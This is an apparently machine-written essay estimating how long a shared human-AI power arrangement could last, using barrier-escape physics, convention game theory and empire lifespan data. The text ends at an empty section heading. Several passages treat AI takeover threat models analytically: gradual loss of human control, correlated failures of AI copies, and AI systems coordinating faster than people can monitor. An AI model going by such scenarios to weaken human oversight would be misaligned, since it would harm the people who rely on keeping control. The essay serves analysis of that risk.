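# How long an unstable arrangement between humans and AI could last

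## What it means for an order to be unstable and still last

In a mixed order, humans and AI systems both hold real power over important decisions. An example would be a country whose ministers set policy and appoint officials while AI systems run its logistics, its cyber defence and most of its research. The ministers could not switch the systems off without great harm, and the systems could not keep running without power stations and chip factories that people operate. Each side then has leverage because it can withhold something the other side needs, or harm it.

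Such a mixed order may not be permanent, because AI systems may keep improving faster than people do, until the systems need people less than people need them. People who see this coming have a reason to take power back early. Either development would end the mixed order. This reasoning may well be right, but it leaves open whether the end would come in years or in centuries. An order with three hundred years left would give twelve generations time to prepare for its successor.

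Physicists and ecologists have for decades studied systems that are bound to change yet stay as they are for a very long time. Their mathematics shows what the lifetime of a mixed order depends on, and how strongly. Nobody can use it to calculate that lifetime, because the quantities that go into it haven't been measured.

### Equilibria, transients and metastable states

An equilibrium is a state that no party has reason to leave and to which the system returns after a small disturbance. A transient is any state that the system will eventually leave, however long that takes. The definition requires an eventual exit because, as *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems* (2026) points out, this separates a long transient from motion that stays slow forever.

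A metastable state is a transient that survives small disturbances and ends only when a rare large one, or a run of small ones, carries the system over a barrier. The barrier is the size of disturbance needed to push the system out of that state for good. *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (2026) applies the word "metastable" to long transients in general, but the narrower sense is more useful for politics because it identifies the arrangements that only a shock can end, meaning a random disturbance such as a war, a coup or a technical failure.

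Whether a state is an equilibrium or only metastable depends partly on its surroundings. A marble at the bottom of a shallow bowl will stay there if the table is still, but will eventually jump out if the table keeps shaking. Similarly, an agreement that neither side wants to break would be an equilibrium if there were no shocks, but is only metastable if large enough shocks occur.

An order that is "not an equilibrium" therefore can't last forever, but it could last for any finite time. In *Long transients in ecology*, Morozov, Abbott and colleagues (2020) call a transient long if its lifetime can grow without limit as some property of the system changes. They show that the time a system spends near an unstable balance, like a pencil standing almost upright, is inversely proportional to the rate at which small deviations grow. The characteristic time is ten years if deviations grow by 10%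 a year, and a hundred years if they grow by 1% a year.

Field data show a similar spread. Hastings, Abbott and colleagues (2018), in *Transient phenomena in ecology*, collected observed cases in which a population or ecosystem looked settled and then changed. They called a regime a long transient only if it persisted for a long time without being truly stable and ended in a change that was much quicker than the regime itself. The cases lasted from a few weeks, for plankton, to about a century, for species that die out long after losing the habitat that could support them.

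### Escape over a barrier

Suppose the division of power between humans and AI is the position of a ball in a hilly landscape. The mixed order is a shallow valley between two others, one where people hold all the power and one where AI systems do, with a ridge separating it from each. Shocks jostle the ball all the time, and after each one it rolls back towards the bottom.

Without shocks the ball would never leave. *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) works through this case: the particle settles in its valley and stays there indefinitely, and only the addition of noise makes the waiting time finite. The result that gives this waiting time bears the name of the physicist Hendrik Kramers:

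mean waiting time ≈ C × exp(barrier height / noise strength)

*Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) reviews the law's proofs. The constant C depends on the shape of the landscape at the valley floor and at the top of the pass. In one dimension, flatter ground at either place makes the lifetime longer. But the exponential affects the lifetime far more. If the ratio of barrier to noise rises from 5 to 7, the lifetime grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

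In each of a series of equal stretches of time, there is a small chance p that a sequence of shocks in the same direction will push the system over the barrier. The shocks must work against the slope throughout, so p shrinks exponentially as the barrier rises. If the system doesn't escape in one stretch, it slides back and the next stretch starts afresh. Escape therefore takes 1/p stretches on average, a number that grows exponentially with the barrier's height.

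The same theory predicts that when noise is weak, the system almost always leaves by the lowest pass. If the two ridges around a mixed order have the same shape, but the one towards AI control is lower by twice the noise strength, the system is about 7.4 times as likely to leave towards AI control as towards human control.

Noise can push a system out of its current state much sooner if the system's internal connections amplify small disturbances before damping them. *Phase Transitions Without Instability* (2025) gives an example in which this amplification raises the escape rate from about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ per unit of time, which is effectively never, to about 0.13. At the higher rate, escape takes about eight units on average. An institution with a high barrier to escape can thus still be short-lived if its parts magnify each other's errors.

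Kramers' formula should be applied to politics with caution. It is so sensitive to the ratio that an error of 2.3 makes the predicted lifetime wrong by a factor of ten. It also assumes a steady stream of small, independent shocks, and wars and financial crises may not fit that assumption. If a single event can be far larger than usual, it may push an order over a barrier that small shocks would take centuries to overcome, and a higher barrier then adds less time than the exponential suggests.

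Ecology has few clear examples of barrier escape. In the best-known case of noise that Hastings and colleagues describe, random disturbances repeatedly set off large swings in an otherwise stable population of Dungeness crab, and the swings then died down. The record covers eight ports on the west coast of the United States over some 45 years. Noise kept the transients going, but no population crossed a barrier into another state. Laboratory communities of microbes are a closer match because they switched slowly between alternative stable states after 20 to 40 generations, but Hastings and colleagues consider the precise mechanism unclear. The case for barrier escape as a model of long-lived orders therefore has to rest on physics and on models of human behaviour, including those of how a population changes its conventions.

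### Slow passage where an equilibrium has vanished

An order can also last after its equilibrium has disappeared. If the landscape changes until the valley and the ridge beside it merge and flatten out, nothing holds the ball in place, but it rolls away very slowly because the ground is nearly level. Mathematicians use the term "ghost" for the place where the valley used to be.

The standard equation for this situation is

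dx/dt = μ + x²

where x is the position of the system and μ is a small positive number that measures how far conditions have moved past the point at which the equilibrium disappeared. With μ below zero there would be a resting point. With μ above zero there is none, and x always increases, but near x = 0 it increases only at the rate μ. *Timing and Shape of Stochastic Autocatalytic Burst Formation* (2019) gives the exact solution, from which the time for the whole passage follows:

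passage time ≈ π/√μ

The passage takes 31 time units at μ = 0.01 and 314 at μ = 0.0001. In both cases, the system spends half of that time crossing the narrow stretch between −√μ and +√μ, where it hardly seems to move. A system that was resting at the equilibrium when the equilibrium vanished starts in the middle of this stretch, so it has only about half the full passage left.

According to *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations* (2008), the inverse square root scaling holds whenever a stable and an unstable equilibrium merge in the ordinary way, however many variables the system has. This dependence is much weaker than Kramers'. To last ten times as long, a system passing a ghost must be a hundred times closer to the point where its equilibrium disappeared.

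Hastings and colleagues give an example from about 70 shallow lakes in the Netherlands. A fall in the water level let water plants spread, and the water became clear. When the level rose again, the clear state was no longer stable. Some lakes turned turbid at once, while others stayed clear for more than four years. An observer visiting one of the lakes that stayed clear would have seen no sign of instability in its third year.

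Ghosts make it hard to judge an order by its record. Morozov and colleagues describe a model of ocean oxygen and plankton in which conditions have just passed the critical point. The oxygen level stays within 10% of its former equilibrium from about time 30 to time 300, then collapses. *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space*, a modelling study of human societies and the ecosystems they use, also finds long periods of apparent stability followed by rapid collapse, with no recent shock to explain it. A historian of such a system would look for the cause in the last few years before the collapse, although the decisive change had come much earlier.

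An order passing a ghost will end even without a shock, unlike a metastable order, which needs one to end. Noise can still change the timing. Hastings and colleagues note that it spreads out the possible durations, and that disturbances that mostly push the system back uphill delay the end.

### Drift that removes the barrier

Drift is a steady change in underlying conditions that lowers the barrier or moves the system without any shock. In a mixed order, the most obvious candidate is a rise in an AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help. As independence rises, people lose leverage, and smaller shocks are enough to end the arrangement.

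The equation for slow passage also describes the approach to the critical point, once μ is negative. Write it as dx/dt = x² − m, where m is the margin that remains before the equilibrium disappears. The system then has a stable resting point at −√m and an unstable one at +√m, and the barrier between them works out as

barrier height = (4/3) × m^(3/2)

If drift reduces the margin at a constant rate r, starting from m₀, then m = m₀ − rt, and the barrier is gone after m₀/r years. The barrier shrinks proportionally faster than the margin, so when half the margin is left, only 35% of the barrier remains. If the barrier began at ten times the noise strength, it is about 3.5 times the noise strength at that point, and the exponential part of Kramers' formula has shrunk by a factor of roughly 640.

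An order under slow drift is therefore likely to end before its barrier has vanished, because an ordinary shock can push it over the lowered barrier. If the drift is fast and shocks are rare, the order may instead survive to the critical point and then change slowly near the ghost of its former equilibrium. In that case, the formula π/√μ would overstate the time left, because it assumes that conditions stop changing, while continued drift keeps making the slope steeper.

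Hastings and colleagues exclude outside drift, such as a warming climate, from their classification, but they include slow change that comes from within the system. One example is the spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on fir trees and breeds much faster than they grow. In a model that Hastings and colleagues cite, which broadly agrees with field counts of the insect, the budworm stays rare for many generations while the foliage slowly recovers. Eventually there is enough foliage to support an outbreak, which damages the trees, and the cycle starts again. In the model, nothing outside the forest has to change for an outbreak to begin.

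The budworm is the closer parallel for a mixed order in one respect, since much of the drift would come from within the order if the people in it use their AI systems to build better ones and hand over more work each year because the last handover went well.

### Hazard rates, half-lives and survival curves

Comparing these mechanisms with each other, or with records of past institutions, requires common measures. The hazard rate is the chance that an arrangement ends in the next year, given that it has lasted until now. The survival curve shows the chance that it lasts beyond any given number of years, and the half-life is the age at which that chance falls to one half.

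The simplest case is a hazard rate h that never changes. The chance of lasting t years is then e^(−ht), the mean life is 1/h, and the half-life is about 0.69/h. At 1% a year, the mean life is 100 years and the half-life is 69. The half-life is shorter because a few arrangements last very long and pull the mean up; only 37% last 100 years.

| Constant hazard rate per year | Mean life (years) | Half-life (years) | Chance of lasting 75 years |
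|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 93% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 139 | 69% |
| 1% | 100 | 69 | 47% |
| 2% | 50 | 35 | 22% |
| 5% | 20 | 14 | 2% |

For an even chance of lasting 75 years, or about three generations, an order needs a hazard rate of about 0.92% a year. A yearly risk of 5% leaves almost no chance of lasting that long, though it may sound tolerable to a government with an election in four years.

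A constant hazard rate is memoryless, so an arrangement 200 years old is as likely to end in the coming year as one founded last year. Metastable states behave this way when noise is weak. Berglund cites a 1983 proof by Day that the waiting time for escape then follows the exponential curve above. This lets us translate between barriers and hazard rates. For an order with a hazard rate of 1% a year, adding 2 to the ratio of barrier to noise cuts the hazard rate to 0.14% and raises the chance of lasting 75 years from 47% to 90%. Subtracting 2 instead lowers that chance to 0.4%.

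Two orders with the same mean life of 100 years can have very different chances of ending early. A memoryless order, whose chance of ending is the same every year, has a 22% chance of ending within the first 25 years. An order slowly passing a ghost, the remnant of an equilibrium that no longer exists, is very unlikely to end that early. Its survival curve is almost flat for most of its length and then falls steeply.

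Drift makes the hazard rate climb with time, so the speed at which the risk grows can matter more than the risk at the start. Suppose a mixed order begins with a low hazard rate of 0.1% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the half-life would be 693 years. If it doubles every ten years, the half-life is 56 years, and the order has about a 7% chance of lasting 75 years.

### What counts as the end

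These numbers are meaningful only if we specify which event counts as the end. For people in a mixed order, the end could be any of at least three events: losing formal office, losing effective influence, or losing the means to recover that influence.

The end of formal office is the easiest to date, because someone repeals a law or leaves a post, but it can also be the least informative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a path on which people and institutions delegate one decision after another, each time for good reasons, until they keep formal authority but have lost effective influence. The ministers in the example would still sign every order, but they could no longer write a different one and have it carried out.

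Effective influence needs its own definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals, reliably achieve them, and change them later. On this view, people can delegate a great deal and stay in control. They can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI systems merely disrupt what people are trying to do. Chin and colleagues stress that control comes in levels and is always relative to someone. A cabinet might keep control of foreign policy after losing control of the electricity grid, and a small group of officials might keep control after the voters have lost it. The date influence ends therefore depends on whose influence it is and which decisions count as important.

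Losing the means to recover is the most serious of the three events and the hardest to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only when both influence and every realistic way of restoring it are gone. They warn that a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Proving that requires an explanation of why the routes back are closed, for example because no one is left who can run the essential systems by hand. Writers on the subject use the term "lock-in" when such a loss fixes some feature of the long-term future.

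The order's expected lifespan can change by a large factor depending on which of these events counts as its end. In an invented case, people lose effective influence at a hazard rate of 2% a year. After losing it, they have a 4% chance each year of regaining it, and there is a 4% chance each year that the last route back closes. The order lasts 50 years on average if it ends when people first lose effective influence. But half of these losses are reversed, so the mean time until an irreversible loss is 125 years. People might still hold formal office after both events, or they might lose it in the first week of a coup that is later reversed.

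## Populations that keep an inferior convention

Game theorists have a model of social conventions in which the barrier to abandoning a convention is the number of people who must break with it at the same moment. They can use the model to calculate how long a population will keep a convention that every member would be better off without.

### A barrier made of people

Suppose a group of firms exchange records in pairs, and each firm uses either an old format or a new one. Each firm in a pair earns 1 if both use the old format, 1.5 if both use the new one, and nothing if their formats differ. No firm knows whom it will meet next, so each looks at the share x of firms that used the new format in the last round. A firm earns 1.5x on average with the new format and 1 − x with the old one. These are equal at x = 0.4, and we can assume firms switch at that point.

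A firm's best reply is the format that earns it more, given what the others did. If everyone uses the old format, a firm that switches alone earns nothing, so every firm's best reply is to keep the old one. This makes the old convention an equilibrium, even though every firm would earn 50% more if they all used the new format. If three firms out of ten try the new format anyway, they return to the old one in the next round.

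Suppose that in every round each firm has a probability of 0.1, independently of the others, of mistakenly choosing the format that is not its best reply. Usually too few firms err at once to change the best reply, but eventually at least 40% of them err in the same round, and the new format then becomes the best reply for all of them. The old convention is an equilibrium of the game, but with these errors it is only metastable.

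The chance that exactly k of n firms err in one round is

C(n, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(n−k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k firms out of n. With ten firms, the convention falls when four or more err. The chance of exactly four errors is 210 × 0.0001 × 0.531, or 1.12%. Five errors add 0.15%, and six or more add another 0.01%. The total is 1.28% per round, so the expected wait is 1/0.0128, or about 80 rounds.

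| Players | Errors needed at once | Chance per round | Expected wait (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 80 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.04% | 2,400 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 42 million |
| 100 | 40 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 340 trillion |

The required share is 40% in every row, but in a larger group the share of players who err varies less around its average of 10%. Each additional player multiplies the wait by roughly e^0.31, or 1.37. The wait therefore grows exponentially with the number of players, as it does with the ratio of barrier to noise in Kramers' formula. Ellison (1993) concluded in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that, in practice, when the members of a large population meet at random, history largely determines what they do.

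### Stochastic stability

The new convention can also be dislodged, but much less easily. With ten firms, at least seven must err at once before the old format becomes the best reply again. That takes about 110,000 rounds on average, so in the long run the old convention holds for 0.07% of rounds.

If the error rate falls to 1%, the old convention lasts about 500,000 rounds and the new one about 860 billion, so the population spends 0.00006% of the time in the old convention. This share approaches zero as errors become rarer, because leaving the old convention takes four simultaneous errors and leaving the new one takes seven. A convention is stochastically stable if its share of the time does not approach zero as the error rate does.

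*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) used this method to reduce the many equilibria of a game to a few "long-run equilibria". Peyton Young published a related model the same year. In Young's model, as *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) describes it, the players eventually all follow one convention for so long that nobody remembers any other, and random mistakes then determine which conventions survive in the long run.

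For a game with two conventions, the method compares the minimum number of errors needed to dislodge each one. The convention with the higher minimum is stochastically stable. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution*, calls the minimum for each convention its radius and connects it to the speed of change. Speed needs separate attention because, as the calculation above shows, lowering the error rate makes the eventual winner more certain but delays its arrival.

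The convention that wins need not be the better one. *Evolutionary games on graphs* illustrates the method with the stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if they cooperate but can catch a hare alone. If a shared stag is worth 5 and a hare 3, hunting stag is the best reply only when at least 60% of the others do so. A population of stag hunters therefore switches once more than 40% hunt hare by mistake, while a population of hare hunters switches only when 60% hunt stag by mistake. The stag convention disappears even though it pays more. A mixed order could likewise serve both people and AI systems better than any alternative but have the lowest barrier to being overturned.

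The prediction also depends on errors being equally common under both conventions. If firms under the new format erred 30% of the time, switching back would take about 94 rounds instead of 110,000. *Spatial effect on stochastic dynamics of bistable evolutionary games* (2014) finds that with unequal error rates, which convention lasts longer may change as the population grows. Even with equal error rates, the outcome can depend on the error rate and the population size. *Long-run behavior of games with many players* describes a model in which one convention wins as errors vanish in a population of fixed size, while the other wins if the error rate is fixed and the population is large enough. Calling an order doomed therefore requires knowing something about how often people deviate from it and from its rival.

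### Neighbours instead of crowds

The figure of 42 million rounds depends on every firm responding to all the others. Suppose instead that the 50 firms stand in a ring and each deals only with its two neighbours. A firm then switches if one neighbour uses the new format, because that neighbour is half of its contacts, which is above the 40% threshold. If two adjacent firms adopt the new format by mistake in the same round, both keep it, and their outer neighbours adopt it in the next round. The chance that at least one adjacent pair makes this mistake is about 37% per round. The new format then takes about 24 more rounds to spread around the ring, even if no other pair errs.

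Ellison (1993) studied rings of this kind, in which each player is linked to everyone within a set distance. On these rings, the wait has an upper limit that doesn't depend on population size, because a larger ring has more places where the change can start.

Ellison's later paper makes the more general point that change is faster when it can proceed by small steps between steady intermediate states. If the 50 firms formed five separate groups of ten, each group could switch independently and would then stay switched. All five would have switched after about 180 rounds on average.

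Montanari and Saberi prove in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games* that a new convention spreads slowly through well-connected networks, such as random ones, and quickly through poorly connected ones that resemble a line or a grid. Diseases, by contrast, spread fastest where everyone is connected, because one contact is enough to pass on an infection. Someone considering a new convention needs several contacts who already follow it, and in a dense network the early adopters are usually outnumbered.

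### Larger gains and noisier choice

Change can also be fast in a population where everyone responds to everyone else. If the new format's payoff were 3 instead of 1.5, firms would switch once 25% of the others had switched. With 50 firms, 13 simultaneous errors would then be enough to start the change, and the expected wait would fall from 42 million rounds to about 1,000. Doubling the error rate to 20% with the original payoffs has almost the same effect.

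Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, change the way people err. In the calculations so far, the error rate is the same however costly the error. In their main model, people are less likely to make an error that costs them more. If a share x of the population has adopted the new convention, a person who reconsiders chooses it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(β × (1 − (2 + α)x)))

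where α is the payoff gain (0.5 in the example) and β measures how strongly people respond to payoffs. The error rate at the start, when nobody has adopted, is 1/(1 + e^β).

Kreindler and Young prove that a sharp boundary separates slow change from fast change. If the gain is below a critical value, the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of people. If it is above that value, the wait has an upper limit that holds for any number of people. The critical gain depends on the error rate at the start, and solving their equations gives these values:

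| Error rate at the start | Gain above which change is fast |
|---|---|
| 12% or more | any gain |
| 10% | 5% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 1% | 615% |

Above the boundary, change typically takes 20 to 50 revisions per person when the error rate is about 5%. In the firms example, with a 50% gain and a starting error rate of 10%, most of a large population would be using the new format after only about seven revisions per firm. The calculation that gave 42 million rounds for 50 firms used the same payoffs and starting error rate. The main difference is that each firm that tries the new format now reduces what the next firm would lose by trying it, so deviations build up instead of dying out.

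The second model seems closer to political life, since people are more willing to defy an authority after others have defied it. If so, the binomial table greatly overstates how long large groups stay with a bad convention, at least when the error rate is not very small.

Just above the boundary, the population passes the ghost of the old convention, and the wait scales as the inverse square root of the distance from the critical gain. A small rise in the gain can therefore turn a transient that ends only through a rare coincidence of errors into one that ends without it.

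Kreindler and Young also show that if people differ in how much they like each option, a large population behaves just as if its members were making random mistakes. Quite small differences are enough for fast change. Limited information also speeds up change. If each person looks at only three others, a gain above 100% makes change fast at any error rate, because one adopter among the three is then enough reason to switch.

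These results assume that everyone can observe, or sample from, the whole population. *The speed of innovation diffusion in social networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption and gives an upper bound on the expected wait that holds for any network structure. This matters for real societies, where nobody knows the full network and people keep forming and cutting links.

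### When errors coincide

All the long waits above require errors to be independent. This assumption is common, and *Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature* (2025) also makes it when applying the model to partnerships between species. It is hard to defend for people, who follow the same news and live through the same crises, and even harder to defend for copies of one AI system.

Suppose that 15 of the 50 players are copies of one system and all err together in one round out of ten, while the other 35 err independently as before. The copies make up 30% of the population, too few to bring down the convention by themselves. But whenever they err, there is a 27% chance that at least five of the others also err, which brings the total to the 40% needed. The expected wait falls from 42 million rounds to 37 rounds.

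Even reliable copies can do this damage. The wait would stay at 42 million rounds only if their shared error occurred no more than about once in 11 million rounds. But if the copies never erred, they would strengthen the convention, because all 20 errors would have to come from the other 35 players, and the expected wait would be about 140 billion rounds. Putting copies of one system in many posts therefore relies on that system having no common fault. How often different AI systems fail together is an empirical question.

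Much weaker dependence between players' errors can also end the convention early. Suppose the error rate averages 10% but varies from round to round for all 50 players at once, so that any two players' errors have a correlation of 0.05. The convention then lasts about 240 rounds on average under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of such variation. An observer comparing two players could easily overlook a correlation this small, and would then overestimate the convention's lifetime by a factor of more than 100,000.

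### From firms to political orders

A mixed order is partly a convention of this kind. A general, an engineer or an AI system has reason to carry out the ministers' decisions as long as most others do, since refusing alone achieves little and may be punished. The order's lifetime then depends on how many actors must stop complying at about the same time, and on how independently they decide. Merging 50 independent agencies into ten would cut the wait in the binomial example from 42 million rounds to 80. Giving all 50 agencies the same AI adviser could shorten it as much, even though they would remain formally separate.

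The length of a round in the model depends on how often the actors reconsider. A convention that lasts 2,400 rounds lasts 2,400 years if they reconsider annually, and less than seven years if they do so daily. For software that reconsiders every second, even 42 million rounds would pass in about 16 months. Kreindler and Young would count a change that takes 20 to 50 revisions as fast, but it would take 80 to 200 years if people reconsidered only at elections held every four years.

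The model leaves out several things that matter in such arrangements. Its payoffs are fixed, but a rise in the AI systems' independence would change what each side gains from compliance. Its players have equal influence, whereas a power grid operator has more than most ministries. The players also have the same interests, and none of them can use force. They respond only to what others have just done, so none of them switches early in the expectation that others will follow.

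The most serious omission is organised switching. *Coalitional stochastic stability* argues that the standard method can give unrealistic results where groups can act together. In the example, firms that could sign a contract would need one meeting to switch instead of 42 million rounds. A group of 34 of the 50 firms would gain at once by changing format together, because each would earn 0.68 × 1.5, or 1.02, instead of 1. A group of 20 would earn only 0.6 each in the first round, but the other 30 would follow in the next, and everyone would then earn about 1.5.

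*Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (2015) adds such groups to the model and allows them to make mistakes. As the chance of a mistake approaches zero, the outcomes that remain are strong Nash equilibria, which no group can leave to the benefit of all its members, and closed cycles, in which play keeps moving among the same few outcomes. The old format is not a strong Nash equilibrium, since all 50 firms would gain by leaving it together.

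The number of actors still matters when they coordinate deliberately, because 20 conspirators are harder to recruit and keep secret than four. But changing the order then depends less on chance than on whether its opponents can find one another, trust one another and agree on a date. Rulers who can prevent that may keep a widely disliked order in place for a long time. AI systems that can exchange messages in seconds could remove this protection unless people can monitor or restrict the exchange.

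## Empires and premodern states

Records of past states give lifetimes in years, rather than in the rounds used in models of conventions. Several hundred empires and states have ended since the third millennium BC, and historians have approximate start and end dates for most of them. Since 2011, researchers have used these dates to test whether an old state is more likely than a young one to end in the coming year.

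If a state's risk of collapse stays constant as it ages, that would suggest random shocks against an unchanging barrier, while a rising risk would suggest drift. Published studies disagree about which pattern the historical record shows.

### Measuring empires with an atlas

The political scientist Rein Taagepera began compiling the data in the 1960s and 1970s. In *Size and duration of empires* (1978), he defined an empire as any large sovereign entity whose parts are not sovereign. He measured the areas of more than 100 empires and states on maps in historical atlases, usually with a planimeter, which measures the area inside an outline, and plotted each area against time. He expected errors of about 10%.

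In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997), Taagepera defined an empire's duration as the time it spent above half of its stable maximum size. The median was 130 years, and only about 25 large polities lasted more than 200. Empires that expanded slowly tended to last slightly longer. Typical durations did not change over 5,000 years, although the largest empires of the last 800 years covered more than 80 times the area of the first unified Egypt.

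*Cliopatria*, a newer database of states from 3400 BC to AD 2024, contains nearly 700 large polities that lasted at least 50 years. Most, including the largest, lasted only a few centuries. Whatever let rulers govern more land apparently didn't help them keep it longer.

### Lifetimes without ageing

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman 2011) used Taagepera's data on 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600. Their lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. This implies that an empire had a 0.45% chance of ending each year, regardless of its age, and a half-life of 152 years.

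A sample of 41 lifetimes is too small to rule out moderate ageing. If the hazard rate rose by a third between the ages of 50 and 200, and lifetimes followed a Weibull distribution (a standard model of ageing), a test on a sample this size would miss the rise more often than not.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from a database that economists had built to study trade. The mean lifetime was 298 years and the median was 210, close to the 207 that an exponential curve with this mean predicts. The standard deviation was 310 years, close to the mean, which it would equal in an exponential distribution. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and the curve, gave a p-value of 0.71. The data give no reason to reject a constant hazard rate, though Ciliberti notes that this doesn't prove the rate is constant.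 The test is too lenient when the curve's mean comes from the same data, but the usual correction would still leave the p-value above 0.2.

Two cases strongly affect these figures. The database lists Elam, in what is now Iran, and the Pandyan dynasty of south India as single entities that each lasted around 2,000 years. Without them, the mean falls to 277 years and the standard deviation is about 0.9 times the mean. Removing the longest lifetimes narrows the spread of any sample, so this ratio isn't evidence of ageing. But if historians split Elam into its successive dynasties, the lifetimes would look less exponential.

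Ciliberti attributes the absence of ageing in empires to competition. An old empire may have learned a lot, but its neighbours have been adapting too, so its experience gives it no lasting advantage. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect and use it to explain why old species seem no safer from extinction than young ones.

Ciliberti also tracked size by counting how many of today's countries each empire covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to about 1.5 times their starting size and stayed that size until they ended. Only longer-lived empires shrank noticeably before they ended, usually in the last fifth of their lives. Ciliberti concludes that large empires probably fell to rare outside events, such as a massive invasion or a major climate crisis. The sudden endings resemble escape over a barrier, but a constant size doesn't show that the barrier was constant,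 because an empire can hold all its territory while its treasury empties and its army becomes less loyal.

### A risk that rises for two centuries

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, reached a different result with more data. They compiled MOROS, a database of 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800, from existing datasets and an encyclopedia of empires. They also analysed 291 polities from Seshat, a database of past societies built by archaeologists and historians. The study defined a state as an organisation that enforced rules over a given territory and population.

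Their method, survival analysis, comes from medicine and engineering. For each age, researchers divide the number of states that ended at that age by the number that had lasted until then. If 100 states reached age 150 and 20 ended before 175, the hazard rate in that interval would be about 0.9% a year. Repeating this for every age produces a hazard curve, which would be flat if a state's risk of ending didn't depend on its age.

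In both databases, the risk of termination rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then stayed about the same. *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, from Washington State University, which employs one co-author of *The vulnerability of aging states*, reports a similar pattern in Europe, the early civilisations of the Americas and China. Human mortality, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years without levelling off in this way. Because the risk for states does level off, a few can last for millennia, as the summary of *The vulnerability of aging states* points out.

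The agreement between MOROS and Seshat is reassuring, but they aren't independent tests, because both describe the same history and historians' conventions about when a famous state began and ended will have shaped both.

Selection could explain why the risk levels off. If some states are sturdier than others from the start, the fragile ones end first and sturdy states make up a growing share of the survivors. This lowers the average risk at higher ages even if every state becomes more vulnerable each year. The same effect could hide ageing in Arbesman's and Ciliberti's samples, because the early loss of fragile states can offset the rising risk in each state and leave the average nearly flat.

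### How a state could lose its barrier

Scheffer and colleagues suggest that the causes of ageing include environmental degradation, increasing complexity, growing inequality, and institutions that extract wealth for a few. Tim Kohler, a co-author, argues in the Washington State University article that droughts and other catastrophes are often just triggers, whose effect depends on the society's internal dynamics. In the barrier model, a drought is a shock, and the slow changes that cause ageing are the drift.

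Soil exhaustion, a growing bureaucracy, inequality and extraction could each make it easier for a shock to bring down a state. Exhausted soil leaves less grain in store for a bad year. A larger bureaucracy absorbs tax revenue that could have paid for an army in an emergency. Inequality and extraction increase the number of people who would gain from a rebellion, or at least wouldn't resist one.

By Kramers' formula, if a state's barrier is seven times the noise strength, lowering the barrier by only a tenth would double the hazard rate. The hazard rate would also rise if the barrier stayed the same but the shocks became larger, for example because the state's neighbours grew stronger. We therefore can't tell from a hazard curve alone whether a state became weaker or its surroundings became more dangerous.

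Slower recovery from disturbances is a separate sign that a system's barrier is shrinking. Ecologists call it critical slowing down. In the equation for drift given earlier, recovery time is inversely proportional to the square root of the margin m. If recovery takes twice as long as before, the margin has fallen to a quarter of its earlier value and the barrier to an eighth.

Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), an essay about this research, describes evidence from the Pueblo maize farmers of what is now the southwestern United States. Their societies went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, on average 195 years apart, and recovered more slowly each time. This evidence supports the idea of a falling barrier more directly than a list of lifetimes does, because it follows the same societies over time. But there were only four crises, and the Pueblo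 societies might not qualify as states under the definition used for MOROS.

A falling barrier may be hard to see from outside. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) presents a game-theoretic model in which factions choose between accepting the political status quo and mounting a costly rebellion. A little discontent is usually harmless, but it can suddenly bring down a state once enough political inequality has built up. In the model, the state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power. Lawson and Oak had no precise data to fit, so they tested only how the results depended on their assumptions. Their model would still explain, without a constant barrier, why so many of Ciliberti's shorter-lived empires ended at full size.

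Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, propose a model driven entirely by drift. An empire's area x changes according to

dx/dt = x × (r − Ω)

where r is its natural rate of expansion and Ω is the burden of administering it, which grows by a fixed percentage each year. The empire expands until Ω equals r and shrinks from then on. The equation fits the recorded areas of 14 empires, from the Mongols to Napoleonic France. For Britain, the fitted burden grows by about 7% a year. The actual number of overseas colonial officers rose from roughly 1,000 in around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, or 5–7% a year on the paper's estimate.

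The fit is weaker evidence for ageing than it appears. The equation has every empire eventually decline, and Roman and colleagues chose empires that had declined. They also measure the burden differently from case to case, using colonial officers for Britain, state spending for Qing China, and the square root of GDP for Nazi Germany. Being able to choose the measure makes it easier to find one that grows at the rate the equation needs.

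The study also removed some abrupt losses from the data as probable artefacts of record-keeping. One was a 90% fall in the area of the Portuguese Empire between 1820 and 1822. But Brazil, by far the empire's largest territory, declared independence in 1822. Removing that loss makes the decline look more gradual than it was, which favours a model in which a slowly growing burden causes decline.

### A simulation with internal crises

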